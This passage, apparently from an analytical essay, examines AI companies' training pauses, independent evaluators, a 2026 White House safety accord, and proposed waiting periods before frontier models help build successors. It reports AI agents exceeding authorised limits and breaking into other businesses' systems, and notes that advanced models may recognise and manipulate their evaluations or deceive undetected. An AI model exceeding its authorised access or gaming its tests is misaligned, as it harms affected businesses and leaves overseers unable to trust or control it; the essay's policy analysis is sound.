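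The review supports the case for independent checks. OpenAI's engineers were presumably no less able than the reviewers, yet the reviewers found things they had missed. But outside evaluators may not be fully independent. The American Conservative reports that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract that large could give an evaluator more reason to avoid upsetting its client.

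### Pauses despite competition

OpenAI has stopped some of its work more than once while its rivals kept going, so competition does not decide everything. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's own post *Path to Astra* (2026) put the pause in training models for release at two weeks. The pause after the September incident lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

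Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without action by regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI's decisions show that this claim was too strong, but they are weaker evidence against the more modest view that competition limits how long a company can wait. Both training pauses followed incidents, and a company whose agents break into other businesses has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product, so stopping may have been good for OpenAI as well as for everyone else. The pauses also lasted days or weeks, while Amodei wanted to gain a year or two.

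A harder test would be a long delay that no incident had forced, while a rival caught up. Anthropic may have come closest. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic made a sacrifice, but it had a lead to give up, and a company level with its rivals may be less willing to wait. In its prospectus for investors, which the newsletter also quotes, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

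### Problems nobody knows how to solve

Some difficulties would remain even if every company agreed to stop racing. Anthropic says tests cannot yet show conclusively whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It also cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". More advanced systems may be able to recognise and manipulate the tests meant to assess them. Anthropic expects that AI might eventually do much of the research behind its own risk assessments, in which case evaluators would have to consider that the evidence could be false.

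These are the best evidence that AI companies lack ability, but the kind of ability matters. In November Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work, who found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Anthropic evidently employed people who could do this, but they had lacked the time. Nobody can fix a deceptive model in the same way, because nobody yet has a reliable method of recognising one.

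Amodei and some of his critics disagree about which kind of problem matters more. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks of AI very small by making the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi describes this as a belief that well-run operations and moderate caution will be enough. thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of present systems' problems, but considers even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate". Yudkowsky and Soares have similar doubts about the alignment problem, so they look to people more intelligent than any living researcher.

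### The accord and the waiting period

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Despite its name, the accord covers the systems companies are building now. An executive order issued the same day directed officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed.

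The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and in particular to prevent them from entering computer systems without permission. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The agreement does not create a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

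All four layers are forms of organisational design. They might well have caught the wrong settings behind that year's incidents, but they do much less about competition. The accord neither limits the pace of development nor penalises companies that break their commitments. A company that chooses its own auditor may pick one that shares its assumptions. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

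In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of self-improvement. He wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic would voluntarily start with a 14-day wait as an experiment, and might extend it later.

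The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Acting alone, Anthropic was prepared to wait about a sixth to a quarter as long as its chief executive thought the law should require everyone to wait. Some of the difference may come from caution about an untried rule, or from reluctance. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that after self-improvement takes off, reaching a critical level of capability would take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the year or more that Amodei hoped to gain. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

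Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had waited. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for training its next model, and that the 14-day rule exempts work on safety, so Anthropic decides which research is exempt. METR, which agreed in October to assess the company's models and safety practices, may be able to check. A competitor that hasn't promised to wait can use its new model on the first day.
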